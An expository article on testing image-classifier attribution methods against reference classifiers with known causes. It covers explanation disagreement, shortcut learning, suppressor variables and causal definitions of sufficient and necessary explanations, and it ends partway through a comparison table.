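# Reference classifiers with known causes for testing image explanations

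## Image classifiers, explanations and the need for a reference

An image classifier is a computer program that sorts pictures into categories, such as "zebra" and "lion" for photographs, or "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" for chest X-rays. Most are neural networks, which follow no rule that anyone wrote down; their behaviour comes from millions of internal numbers adjusted during training. To find out why a network classified a picture as it did, developers often use attribution methods, which mark the pixels that supposedly led to the decision. These marks are hard to check because nobody knows which pixels led to an ordinary trained network's decision. A reference classifier is one whose makers know which parts of the image its output depends on, from how they built or measured it. They can therefore tell whether an explanation of its output is right or wrong.

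### From pixels to scores

For a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, comes to 150,528 of them, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A second function, softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If zₖ is the logit of class k, its probability is

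pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the logits are 2 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia, the probability of pneumonia is 0.88. If the second logit falls to −2, that probability rises to 0.98, although the pneumonia logit has not changed. An explanation of the logit can therefore differ from an explanation of the probability, and anyone who tests an explanation has to say which of the two it explains.

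An attribution map gives each pixel a number for its importance to the chosen output. Some maps use signed numbers, positive for pixels that raise the score and negative for pixels that lower it. Others, like the maps that *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) compares, keep only the magnitude. Software usually displays the map as a coloured overlay on the picture.

### How the methods compute a map

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey several dozen methods. The ones that matter here fall into four families.

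The simplest is the gradient: how fast the score f changes when pixel i changes by a tiny amount, ∂f/∂xᵢ. It misleads where the score has levelled off. In an example of Sarpong and Commey, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) and the single input is x = 1. Setting the input to zero would cost 0.993 of the score, yet the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline image x′, often all black, and adding up the gradient along a straight line to the real image:

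IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The values for all pixels sum to f(x) − f(x′), which in the example is the full 0.993. SmoothGrad, another gradient-based method, averages the gradient over many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the score and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it splits each unit's share of the score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions, so that the total stays constant down to the pixels. DeepLIFT works similarly, but it also runs the network on a baseline image and distributes the difference between the two scores.

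Grad-CAM works at a late layer of a convolutional network, where the image has become a stack of small grids, each showing where some pattern occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image. The map can be no finer than the grids, so with 7 by 7 grids and a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

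The remaining family of methods changes the input and measures the effect on the output. Occlusion slides a patch over the image and records how far the score drops at each position. LIME hides random combinations of regions and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores, and the weights are the explanation. SHAP credits each region with its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This is the average change in score when the region is added to those already visible, taken over every order in which the regions could be added. RISE applies many random masks and rates each pixel by the network's scores when that pixel was visible.

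Many of these methods need a removal value to replace pixels that are "taken away", such as black, grey, a blur or the baseline image of integrated gradients. The choice affects the explanation. For example, with a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, regardless of how the network uses that pixel.

### One image, several maps

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then measured disagreement on ResNet-18, a standard network trained on ImageNet photographs. They ranked all pixels by importance under different gradient methods and correlated the rankings. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, about what two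 random orderings would give, and other pairs of gradient methods had similarly low correlations.

LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also fits a weighted sum, correlated at 0.90 in the same study. This agreement is limited evidence for either method, because both hide the same large regions and fit the same kind of formula to the scores, so an error caused by hiding regions would appear in both. The comparison also used regions, which are much coarser than the pixels on which the gradient methods disagreed.

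Explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey take a classifier with two inputs, f = x₁ × x₂, and an image in which both equal 1. Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) gives each input half the credit. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second input, because only that input differs from the baseline. Each answer is correct for its own comparison. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, points out the same effect within single methods, where changing the settings changes the map. It also notes that black can be a poor stand-in for "absent". In a chest X-ray, for example, black ordinarily means air, which is itself information about the lung.

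Other maps are wrong on any reading. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that suppresses negative signals as they pass back through the network. Sarpong and Commey recount that when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones in 2018, guided backpropagation produced much the same maps as before. A map that hardly changes when everything the network has learned is gone is a poor guide to what it learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this insensitivity among the known faults of some attribution methods. It recommends attribution methods for triage and debugging but not, on their own, for explaining a network's internal computation.

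### An X-ray with a mark in the corner

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays supplied by a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The cancer centre has many more cancer cases, and it stamps the time in the top-left corner of its images, so a network can do well by detecting the stamp. The stamp is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that the designers did not intend the classifier to use. If the designers suspected the stamp, they could add it to images or remove it and see whether the predictions change. Usually they do not know what to suspect, so they look at attribution maps. If the map highlights the lung, either the network depends on the lung, or it depends on the stamp and the map is wrong. The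 designers cannot tell which from the map alone.

A real case shows how much evidence can accumulate without settling the matter. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking images by hospital alone, without looking at them, predicted the label with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.861, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

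Zech and colleagues then varied the link between hospital and disease while keeping the overall number of pneumonia cases fixed. When both hospitals supplied the same share of cases, the network scored 0.739 on their images and 0.732 on Indiana's. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and 0.641 on Indiana's. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital of origin.

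It does not show which pixels they used. A separate network, trained to name the hospital, correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, and its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. These heatmaps also describe only the network trained to name hospitals. The pneumonia network may have identified the hospital from the token, from traces of image processing spread over the whole picture, or from both. Nobody has a correct map for the pneumonia network, so it can't be used to grade attribution methods.

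### Why human marks and deleted pixels do not settle it

One common substitute for the correct map is an expert's outline of the part of the image they consider relevant. The test measures how much the attribution map overlaps the outline, or whether the map's highest point falls inside it. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes a 2022 benchmark by Saporta and colleagues in which all seven methods tested on chest X-rays did significantly worse than radiologists. This could be because the maps misrepresent what the network relies on, or because the network relies on something a radiologist would not point to, and the score cannot distinguish between the two. In the timestamp example, a correct map would lie entirely outside the radiologist's outline and score zero.

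Asking people which map they like best has the same problem. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) reports a survey with 148 completed forms in which people chose the best of several maps for pictures of animals, without knowing which method had made which. Their choices tended to match the body parts they had said they expected to matter, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. This is useful for designing explanations for people, but it is circular as a test of the classifier, because respondents had no way of knowing whether the network used the trunk. In the now-standard terms used by Zhou and colleagues, agreement with people shows that an explanation is plausible, while a faithful explanation matches what the classifier's output depends on, whether or not that is sensible.

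The other substitute does not involve people. The tester deletes pixels in order of their rank in the map, starting with the highest, and runs the classifier again after each step. If the classifier's score falls quickly, the map counts as good. The area under the falling curve is the deletion score. However, an X-ray with several hundred black specks is off-distribution, meaning it differs from the images used in training, and the network may respond to it erratically. The classifier's score may fall because the important pixels are gone or because the image has become unnatural. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (XAI is short for "explainable AI"), point out that a method could earn a good deletion score by choosing pixels whose removal produces especially unnatural images, and that the deletion score depends heavily on the value that replaces the deleted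 pixels. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, regard the resulting measurements as unreliable for images.

Deletion tests can mislead even when the replacement pixels are realistic. Suppose a classifier outputs "positive" if it finds either of two marks, and an image contains both. Deleting one mark does not change the output, so the test treats whichever mark is deleted first as useless. Zhou and colleagues use this case against deletion tests in general. They also object to a well-known repair, which deletes the top-ranked pixels from all the training images and trains a new network on what is left, so that the network being tested has seen damaged images before. If the original network used only one feature and the new one reaches the same accuracy with another, the test rejects a correct map.

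### Classifiers with a known answer

The alternative is to start from a reference classifier, one for which the correct map is at least partly known. The correct answer for one image is the reference explanation, which can be a mask of the relevant pixels, a ranking of regions, a set of signs or a full set of numbers. Researchers obtain reference classifiers in three ways.

Researchers can write the classifier's rule themselves. Guidotti's seneca-img, one of the systems that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues review, generates pictures with a grid of cells on a black background and places a particular pattern in half of the pictures. The classifier is a short program that looks for this pattern, so the pattern is the reference explanation.

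Researchers can also train an ordinary network on data in which only a known feature predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues reassigned the labels of bird photographs at random, so that the birds themselves no longer predicted the label. They then altered the pictures that had received one of the two labels, for instance by adding a watermark. A network that labels more than 95% of new pictures correctly must get its information from the region where the alteration is made.

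They can instead train the network without controlling which features it learns, then measure what it relies on by intervention, which means changing part of an image while holding the rest fixed. FunnyBirds, by Hesse and colleagues, consists of computer-generated birds with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Removing one part and recording the change in the network's output gives that part's importance. The procedure resembles a deletion test, but it removes a whole wing or beak from a synthetic scene, and the choice of part doesn't depend on the attribution map being tested.

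Miró-Nicolau and colleagues call such work "Synthetic Artificial Intelligence Ground truth" (SAIG) and count sixteen proposals for images. Their term is broader than "reference classifier" because it also covers datasets whose makers decided which part of each picture determines the label and expected any network trained on those pictures to depend on that part.

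## Facts about the data and facts about the classifier

The maker of a dataset can know which part of each picture determines the label without knowing which part a network trained on those pictures depends on. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti note in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) that researchers call both kinds of fact "ground truth". The first kind is about the data. A feature is associated with the label if knowing the feature's value changes the probability of the label. The second kind is about the classifier, whose output depends on a feature if changing only that feature can change the output.

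A feature can be associated with the label without the classifier depending on it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example with two inputs that are always equal and a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both inputs carry the same information about the label, but changing x₂ never changes the output. The same happens in trained networks. For *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a dataset whose designed rule involved objects both in the centre and at the edge of the image. A network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge.

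In the reverse case, the output depends on a feature that has no association with the label. This case is less intuitive, and researchers disagree about what a correct explanation of it is.

### A weight without an association

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, present two small examples. The simpler one, their Example B, has a label Y and two features. X₂ is independent of Y, and

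X₁ = Y − X₂

The best linear model is X₁ + X₂, which equals Y exactly. It gives both features a weight of 1.

To put numbers in, let Y be +1 or −1 and let X₂ be +1 or −1, each decided by its own coin toss. There are four equally likely cases:

| Label Y | X₂ | X₁ = Y − X₂ | Output X₁ + X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

X₂ alone doesn't help predict Y, because each label occurs half the time for either value of X₂. X₁ alone determines the label when it is +2 or −2 but not when it is 0, so the best guess from X₁ is right 75% of the time. With both features, the model is always right. X₂ is a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the label by itself but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another input. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not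 to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model will correct the blood pressure reading for age, which gives weight to a feature that doesn't predict the disease by itself.

Replacing X₂ with 0 in every case lowers the model's accuracy to 75%, so its calculation needs X₂. Yet the output is statistically independent of X₂, so someone who saw only the outputs could learn nothing about X₂. Haufe and colleagues conclude that examples like this put the whole notion of a model "using" a feature in doubt. It seems enough to draw the narrower conclusion that "using" covers two different facts, and that an explanation has to specify which one it reports.

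### Changing the input and changing the process

Haufe and colleagues also write that interventions on X₂ in Example B would not affect the model's output. This is true for only one of two kinds of intervention. The two kinds correspond to the distinction Janzing and colleagues draw between an object's true features and the numbers someone plugs into the algorithm.

In the first row of the table, Y = +1, X₂ = +1 and X₁ = 0. If X₂ changes to −1 in the process that generates the data, that process also changes X₁ to +1 − (−1) = +2, and the model's output stays at +1. If someone instead changes only the X₂ value fed to the model to −1, X₁ stays at 0, the output falls to −1 and the classification flips.

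The edited pair in the second result, X₁ = 0 and X₂ = −1, is the ordinary input in the last row, so the result is not an artefact of a strange input. Other edits do create off-distribution inputs. For example, raising X₂ to +1 in the second row gives an output of 3, which the process never produces.

### Correlated noise

In Example A, the cancellation is only partial. The label Y is again +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

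X₁ = Y + H₁,  X₂ = H₂

where H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with mean zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. Only X₁ contains the label. The best classifier takes the sign of w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, with weights

w₁ = α,  w₂ = −α c s₁/s₂,  α = 1/√(1 + (c s₁/s₂)²)

The factor α only scales the weights to a standard length. If c = 0, the second weight is zero. Otherwise the classifier uses X₂ to estimate the noise in X₁ and subtracts that estimate.

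The suppressor can have the larger weight. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, consider s₁² = 1, s₂² = 0.15 and c = −0.8, for which the formula gives w₁ = 0.44 and w₂ = 0.90. Adding X₂ raises the accuracy from 84% to 95%, which is a good reason to include it in a classifier trained for accuracy.

The effect of changing the process is less clear in Example A than in Example B, because Example A specifies a correlation and not a mechanism. If H₂ is a source of H₁, a change in H₂ also changes X₁, and the weights cancel the effect on the output. If H₁ is a source of H₂, X₂ can change without affecting X₁, and this changes the output.

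### The statistical association property

Haufe, Wilming and their colleagues turned these examples into a requirement for attribution methods. A method has the statistical association property if any statistically significant non-zero importance that it gives to a single feature xⱼ indicates a statistical association between that feature and the label y. In symbols, with eⱼ for the importance of feature j:

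eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ is not independent of y

The implication holds in only one direction, so a method that marks nothing has the property. Haufe and colleagues present the property as necessary, not sufficient. The definition also doesn't involve the classifier, so a method could satisfy it by correlating every pixel with the label in the training data, without ever running the classifier.

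Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues calculated what common methods assign to X₂ in Example A. All the methods below violate the property when c is not zero. The integrated gradients entry comes from applying that method's definition to a linear model.

| Method | What it gives X₂ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | w₂ |
| LIME | Approximately proportional to w₂ |
| LRP and deep Taylor decomposition, a related method, in their usual forms | A share based on w₂ |
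| Integrated gradients with baseline x′ | w₂(x₂ − x₂′) |
| SHAP, averaging over hidden features as if they were independent | w₂x₂ |
| SHAP, averaging over hidden features given the visible ones | A mixture of terms in x₁ and x₂ |
| Shapley values of explained variance, with a new model for each set of features | (α − 1) / (2√(s₁² + 1)) |
| Partial dependence plot (average output at each value of a feature) | w₂x₂ |
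| Counterfactual explanation (nearest input on the decision boundary) | A change in x₂ as well as x₁ |
| Permutation importance (loss from shuffling a feature) | 2α²c²s₁² |
| Pixel flipping (loss from removing a feature) | α²c²s₁² |

The last row is a version of the deletion test. Removing X₂ makes the classifier worse, so a map that marks X₂ scores better on the test. An evaluator who wants maps to show only features associated with the label can't rely on this test.

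Five methods give X₂ a score of exactly zero. The simplest, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In Example A this covariance is zero for X₂ because the weights have removed everything X₂ shares with the output. Two others, FIRM and marginal plots, use the average output for each value of a feature. The remaining two are PatternAttribution, a form of deep Taylor decomposition that estimates the signal from data, and a version of the explained-variance Shapley value that keeps the original model. All five use the statistics of the training data.

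An earlier experiment by the same group, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023), used images of 8 by 8 pixels. A class pattern occupied the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a disturbance unrelated to the class occupied the upper-left and upper-right corners. Linear classifiers could use the upper-right corner to cancel the disturbance in the upper-left, and with the strongest signal they were almost always right. The researchers counted only pixels in the class pattern as correct. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at a median AUC of about 0.6, while Pattern and FIRM came close to 1. The XAI-TRIS benchmark later extended this design to non-linear problems.

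These scores measure agreement with the data, so they don't show that LIME misdescribed the classifiers, which gave real weight to the upper-right corner. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, the methods that did well on single images, produced maps that barely resembled the image being explained and closely matched their own average over the dataset. That is a drawback for anyone who wants to know why a classifier gave a particular image its label.

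### Why a faithful explanation can still mislead

Haufe and colleagues argue that an explanation can be faithful to the model and still not serve the purposes people want it for. Suppose a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using an association between sex and job performance in its training data. Or it may be using sex to remove from another feature a difference between the sexes that is unrelated to performance, which makes its output less dependent on sex overall. A regulator would want to know which, but couldn't tell from the weight.

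Scientific discovery has a similar problem. A doctor who sees a suppressor highlighted may conclude that it is a sign of the disease or, knowing that it isn't, reject a model that works well. What the weights mean also depends on the data. If the two features in Example A had independent noise and each contained part of the signal, a model with the same weights would be adding up evidence from both features instead of cancelling noise.

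Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how far a natural reading can go wrong. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise. In their set-up 15% of patients have diabetes, the average of C is 60, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A glucose reading of 135 then means a 66% probability of diabetes if C was 60, but less than 0.1% if C was 110, because the breakfast accounts for the high reading. Shapley values accordingly give a large breakfast a negative contribution to diabetes. As a description of the best prediction this is right. As medical advice it would be absurd.

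Their remedy, cc-Shapley, uses a diagram of what causes what. It gives the breakfast a score of zero and credits its usefulness to the glucose reading. The method needs the diagram to be correct and each variable to mean the same thing throughout the dataset. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that images typically don't meet the second requirement, since the same pixel may show an ear in one photograph and grass in the next.

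### Why marking the suppressor can be correct

Researchers who test faithfulness, such as Zhang and colleagues, count a mark on X₂ as correct because X₂ influences the output. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti define the importance of a part as f(x) − f(x without the part), and they keep this definition even when the classifier relies on correlations that its makers would regard as spurious.

No method can meet both standards in the first row of Example B. With 0 as the removal value, removing X₂ lowers the output from 1 to 0, so X₂ has an importance of 1. Removing X₁ changes nothing, because X₁ is already 0. The reference explanation therefore assigns all the importance to X₂, which has no association with the label. A method with the statistical association property must assign X₂ no importance, so it fails the faithfulness test.

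An explanation can also be compatible with the association property but wrong about the model. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the two inputs are always equal and the model reads only x₁. When both inputs are 1, the version of SHAP that averages over hidden features given the visible ones assigns x₂ a value of 1/4. This is compatible with the association property if the inputs are associated with the label, but the model does not use x₂. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same with health survey data. They trained a model to predict death within five years without giving it body mass index, and this version of SHAP still gave body mass index some of the credit. They note that this could help detect a model that has reconstructed a sensitive feature from others.

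The association property has its own weakness, which its proponents acknowledge. Let X₁ and X₂ each be +1 or −1 at random, and let the label be their product. Neither feature alone carries information about the label, but together they determine it, so a method with the property may mark neither. Martin and Haufe use a product of two variables to argue that looking at one feature at a time is insufficient. Their argument needs values of ±1, because with the 0 and 1 they print, each variable carries some information about the product. Wilming, Budding and colleagues concede that the same can happen in images when objects of different classes occupy the same locations, so that the relation between pixels separates the classes.

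Much of the dispute is therefore about purpose. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that knowing how a model depends on its inputs can be useful for debugging. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to remove unused inputs and needs a list of everything the model uses, including suppressors. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents a method for reducing "false positives", which include marks that a faithfulness test would count as hits.

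### Which purpose needs which reference

Chen and colleagues tested the two standards on two tasks. In the first, they trained a model on records from the lender LendingClub to predict whether a borrower would default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP values, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from the version of SHAP that assumes each input can be changed separately. In the second, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The version of SHAP that spreads credit among correlated features found more of those 40 genes.

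Testing whether an attribution method is faithful requires a reference based on the classifier's dependence on its input, which is why the definition of a reference classifier refers to dependence and not to association. An applicant who wants the bank's model to reach a different decision also needs to know what the model depends on. A researcher looking for unknown signs of a disease needs facts about the data, and the classifier is at most a tool for finding them. Someone searching for shortcuts needs both kinds of fact, because dependence alone would also flag suppressors, and association alone would flag features that the classifier doesn't use.

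Neither reference shows what would change the outcome in the world. Changing an applicant's income to the average in the bank's records lowers the predicted risk if the model uses income that way, but it doesn't change what the applicant earns. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) argues that the effect of changing a model's input is not, in general, evidence of a cause in real life.

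Lighting is a plausible suppressor in images. Haufe and colleagues mention it along with weather and objects that cover part of the target, and *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) suggests that background elements could act as suppressors by representing the lighting conditions. Suppose a factory uses a camera and a classifier to sort parts into pale and dark. A pale part contributes 60 units of brightness and a dark one 40. A lamp adds between 20 and 120 units, the same amount to the part and to the black wall behind it, independently of which part is in view. The classifier subtracts the wall's brightness from the part's and outputs "pale" if the difference is above 50.

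In one picture the part measures 130 and the wall 70, so the difference is 60 and the output is "pale". Editing the file to make the wall 90 reduces the difference to 40 and changes the output to "dark". Turning up the lamp by 20 units instead raises the part to 150 and the wall to 90, so the output stays "pale". A faithful map has to mark the wall. An engineer who sees that map might suspect a shortcut, such as pale parts having been photographed against a different wall. The map can't show whether this is true, but
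comparing the wall's brightness for pale and dark parts in the training data can. If the brightness doesn't differ, it is a suppressor, and cropping out the wall would make the classifier worse.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tried to separate the two cases with photographs of cats and dogs. For one group of networks, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a potential shortcut. For another, they put it on half of each, so that it carried no information about the label but could act as a suppressor where it covered the animal. The first group had an AUC of 0.92 on new pictures with the same imbalance and 0.79 on balanced ones, which is strong evidence that these networks used the watermark as a shortcut. The second group had an AUC of about 0.89 on both.

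The attribution maps hardly reflected this. With all five methods, pixels in the watermarked area typically received about twice the average importance when a watermark was present, whichever group the network was in. The difference between the groups explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in that importance. This is strong evidence against using these maps to find shortcuts, but weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful, because the second group may also have used the watermark's pixels to cancel its effect on the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues attribute the high importance mainly to the watermark's visual prominence. They compared overall accuracy with and without watermarks, but did not measure how much each network's output for a given picture depended on the watermark, so the experiment has no reference explanation to check an individual map against.

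## What it means for pixels to cause a classification

A reference explanation must identify which pixels of one particular image led to one particular output. This is narrower than establishing whether a classifier depends on a feature, which concerns its behaviour across many images. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) similarly distinguishes the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer from the claim that one man's smoking caused his lung cancer. Claims about a particular case, such as the second, are claims about actual causation.

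Someone can know a classifier's rule completely and still not know which pixels to mark. For example, an image might have two squares on a plain background, A on the left and B on the right. The classifier outputs 1 if it finds A or B, and 0 otherwise, so it outputs 1 for this image. If we remove a square by painting over it with the background, the output stays the same, but if we remove both, it changes to 0. It isn't obvious whether the correct explanation is A, B, both or neither.

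### Actual cause

Halpern and Judea Pearl's account starts from a causal model, a list of variables with an equation for each that defines its value in terms of the others. Factors outside the model set the starting values, and one such setting is called a context. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value, and the remaining equations then determine the other variables' values. For the two squares, the variables a and b are each 1 if the corresponding square is present and 0 if not. The third variable is the output o, and its equation is the classifier's rule.

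The simplest test of causation is the "but-for" test used in law, under which A caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without A. The test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw plainly caused the bottle to shatter, but it does not pass the test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

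Halpern's definition repairs the test. The fact that some variables X have the values x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X did have the values x, and the outcome did occur.
2. There are other values for X that would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables frozen at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

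Condition 2 lets us freeze the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws.

In the two-square image, changing one square's pixels doesn't change the other's, so freezing makes no difference. An actual cause is then a minimal set of pixels that changes the output if all of them change together. If the rule is "A and B", each square is a cause, since removing either one changes the output. If the rule is "A or B", the two squares together are a single cause, and each square alone is only what Halpern calls part of a cause.

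By two earlier versions of the definition, however, A alone is a cause under "A or B", and so is B alone. Those versions let other variables take values they did not have, so we can suppose that B is absent, in which case A makes the difference. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

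### Sufficient, necessary and complete explanations

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply a related definition of explanation to images. It is relative to a set of contexts, which here means the images one treats as possible. A set of pixel values explains an output if:

- fixing those pixels at those values produces the output in every one of the images;
- in each image that has those values and that output, at least one of the pixels belongs to an actual cause;
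- no smaller set meets these two conditions;
- at least one of the images has those values and that output.

Suppose the possible images are the four combinations of squares A and B being present or absent. Under "A or B", A alone is an explanation because its presence guarantees the output whether or not B is present, and B alone is an explanation for the same reason. Under "A and B", only the pair is an explanation.

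Chockler and Halpern use a case like "A or B" to criticise a stricter definition of explanation that Mothilal and colleagues proposed in 2021. Three people may vote for a candidate, and one vote is enough to win. The stricter definition requires some subset of the explanation to be an actual cause by itself, in every context where the explanation's values and the outcome hold. When all three people vote, the only actual cause is the three votes together, so they are also the only explanation under this definition. Chockler and Halpern find it more natural to say that any one vote explains the result.

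Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, simplify the model further. Each pixel is either visible or masked, meaning replaced by a removal value, and the outcome is whether the classifier still gives the class it gave the whole image. They define three kinds of explanation:

- A **sufficient explanation** is a set of pixels that keeps the class when everything else is masked, and that has no smaller subset with this property.
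- A **necessary explanation** is a set of pixels whose masking changes the class when everything else stays visible, again with no smaller subset that does so.
- A **complete explanation** is both sufficient and necessary, with no smaller subset that is both.

Under "A or B", {A} and {B} are each sufficient, and only {A, B} is necessary. Under "A and B", only {A, B} is sufficient, and {A} and {B} are each necessary. The complete explanation is {A, B} under both rules.

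Kelly and Chockler also discuss contrastive explanations, which come from work on logic. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can be given other values to change the class while the rest of the image stays the same. If "absent" is the only other value a square can have, this is the same as a necessary explanation. One of their lemmas equates contrastive explanations with sufficient ones. This can't be true of a single image, because under "A or B" the contrastive explanation is {A, B} and the sufficient ones are {A} and {B}. The lemma holds if the contrastive explanations are for the blank image, since restoring either A or B alone changes its class.

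If a classifier is monotonic, meaning that once the visible pixels are enough for a class, revealing more never changes it, then masking changes the class only if it hides part of every sufficient explanation. Each necessary explanation therefore overlaps every sufficient one. Real image classifiers are not monotonic. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph of a ladybug in which a small set of pixels was enough for ResNet50, a standard network, to classify it as "ladybug". Revealing at most 20 more pixels changed the class to "eft", a young newt. They therefore propose a stricter kind of sufficient explanation, which must keep the class under many different maskings of the other pixels.

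All these definitions depend only on the class, not on the classifier's confidence. In another of Kelly and Chockler's photographs, ResNet50 recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient explanation was tiny and had a confidence of only 0.04, still higher than for any other class. They therefore add an optional threshold, a fraction of the original confidence that the explanation must reach. They also define a 1-complete explanation, which is complete and has the same confidence as the whole image. For the washbasin, this explanation contained 82% of the pixels.

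The answer depends heavily on the definition. Sufficient explanations covered about 4% of the image and 1-complete explanations about 53%, averaged over three networks and three photo collections.

### When absence matters

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only when exactly one of squares A and B is present. With both present the output is 0, and removing either changes it to 1, so {A} and {B} are each necessary. But a blank image also gives 0, so no visible pixels are needed to keep the class, and the sufficient explanation is the empty set. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) explicitly accept this consequence in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*.

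There is no complete explanation. The empty set isn't necessary, neither square alone is sufficient, and the two squares together aren't necessary because masking both leaves the output at 0. Kelly and Chockler argue that a complete explanation always exists because the whole image qualifies if nothing smaller does, but this is true only when the blank image has a different class from the original.

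Now suppose that only A is present, so the output is 1. With the background as the removal value, {A} is sufficient, necessary and complete. But the output also depends on B's absence, since adding B would change it to 0. Masking can't reveal this because it would replace the empty background on the right with the same background. Chockler and Halpern's definition captures it if the possible images include some with B. The presence of A then doesn't guarantee the output, so the explanation becomes "A is present and B is absent".

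A medical classifier that answers "no tumour" poses the same problem. Chockler and Halpern point out that almost any pixel might pass as an explanation, because tumours are so rare that most images with that pixel value show none. They propose considering only images of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring the explanation to hold with very high probability. The explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites. If the smallest possible tumour size is known, a net of healthy pixels spaced more closely than that size would be enough. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, instead show how a scan would have to change before the classifier reported a tumour. They consider masking-based explanations less informative for negative results.

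### One rule, several correct answers

The table gives the answers for an image with both squares. A square's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the classifier's output when the squares are added to a blank image in each of the two orders. Under "A or B", a square adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Under "A and B", it adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. The average is ½ in both cases.

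| | A or B | A and B | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 |
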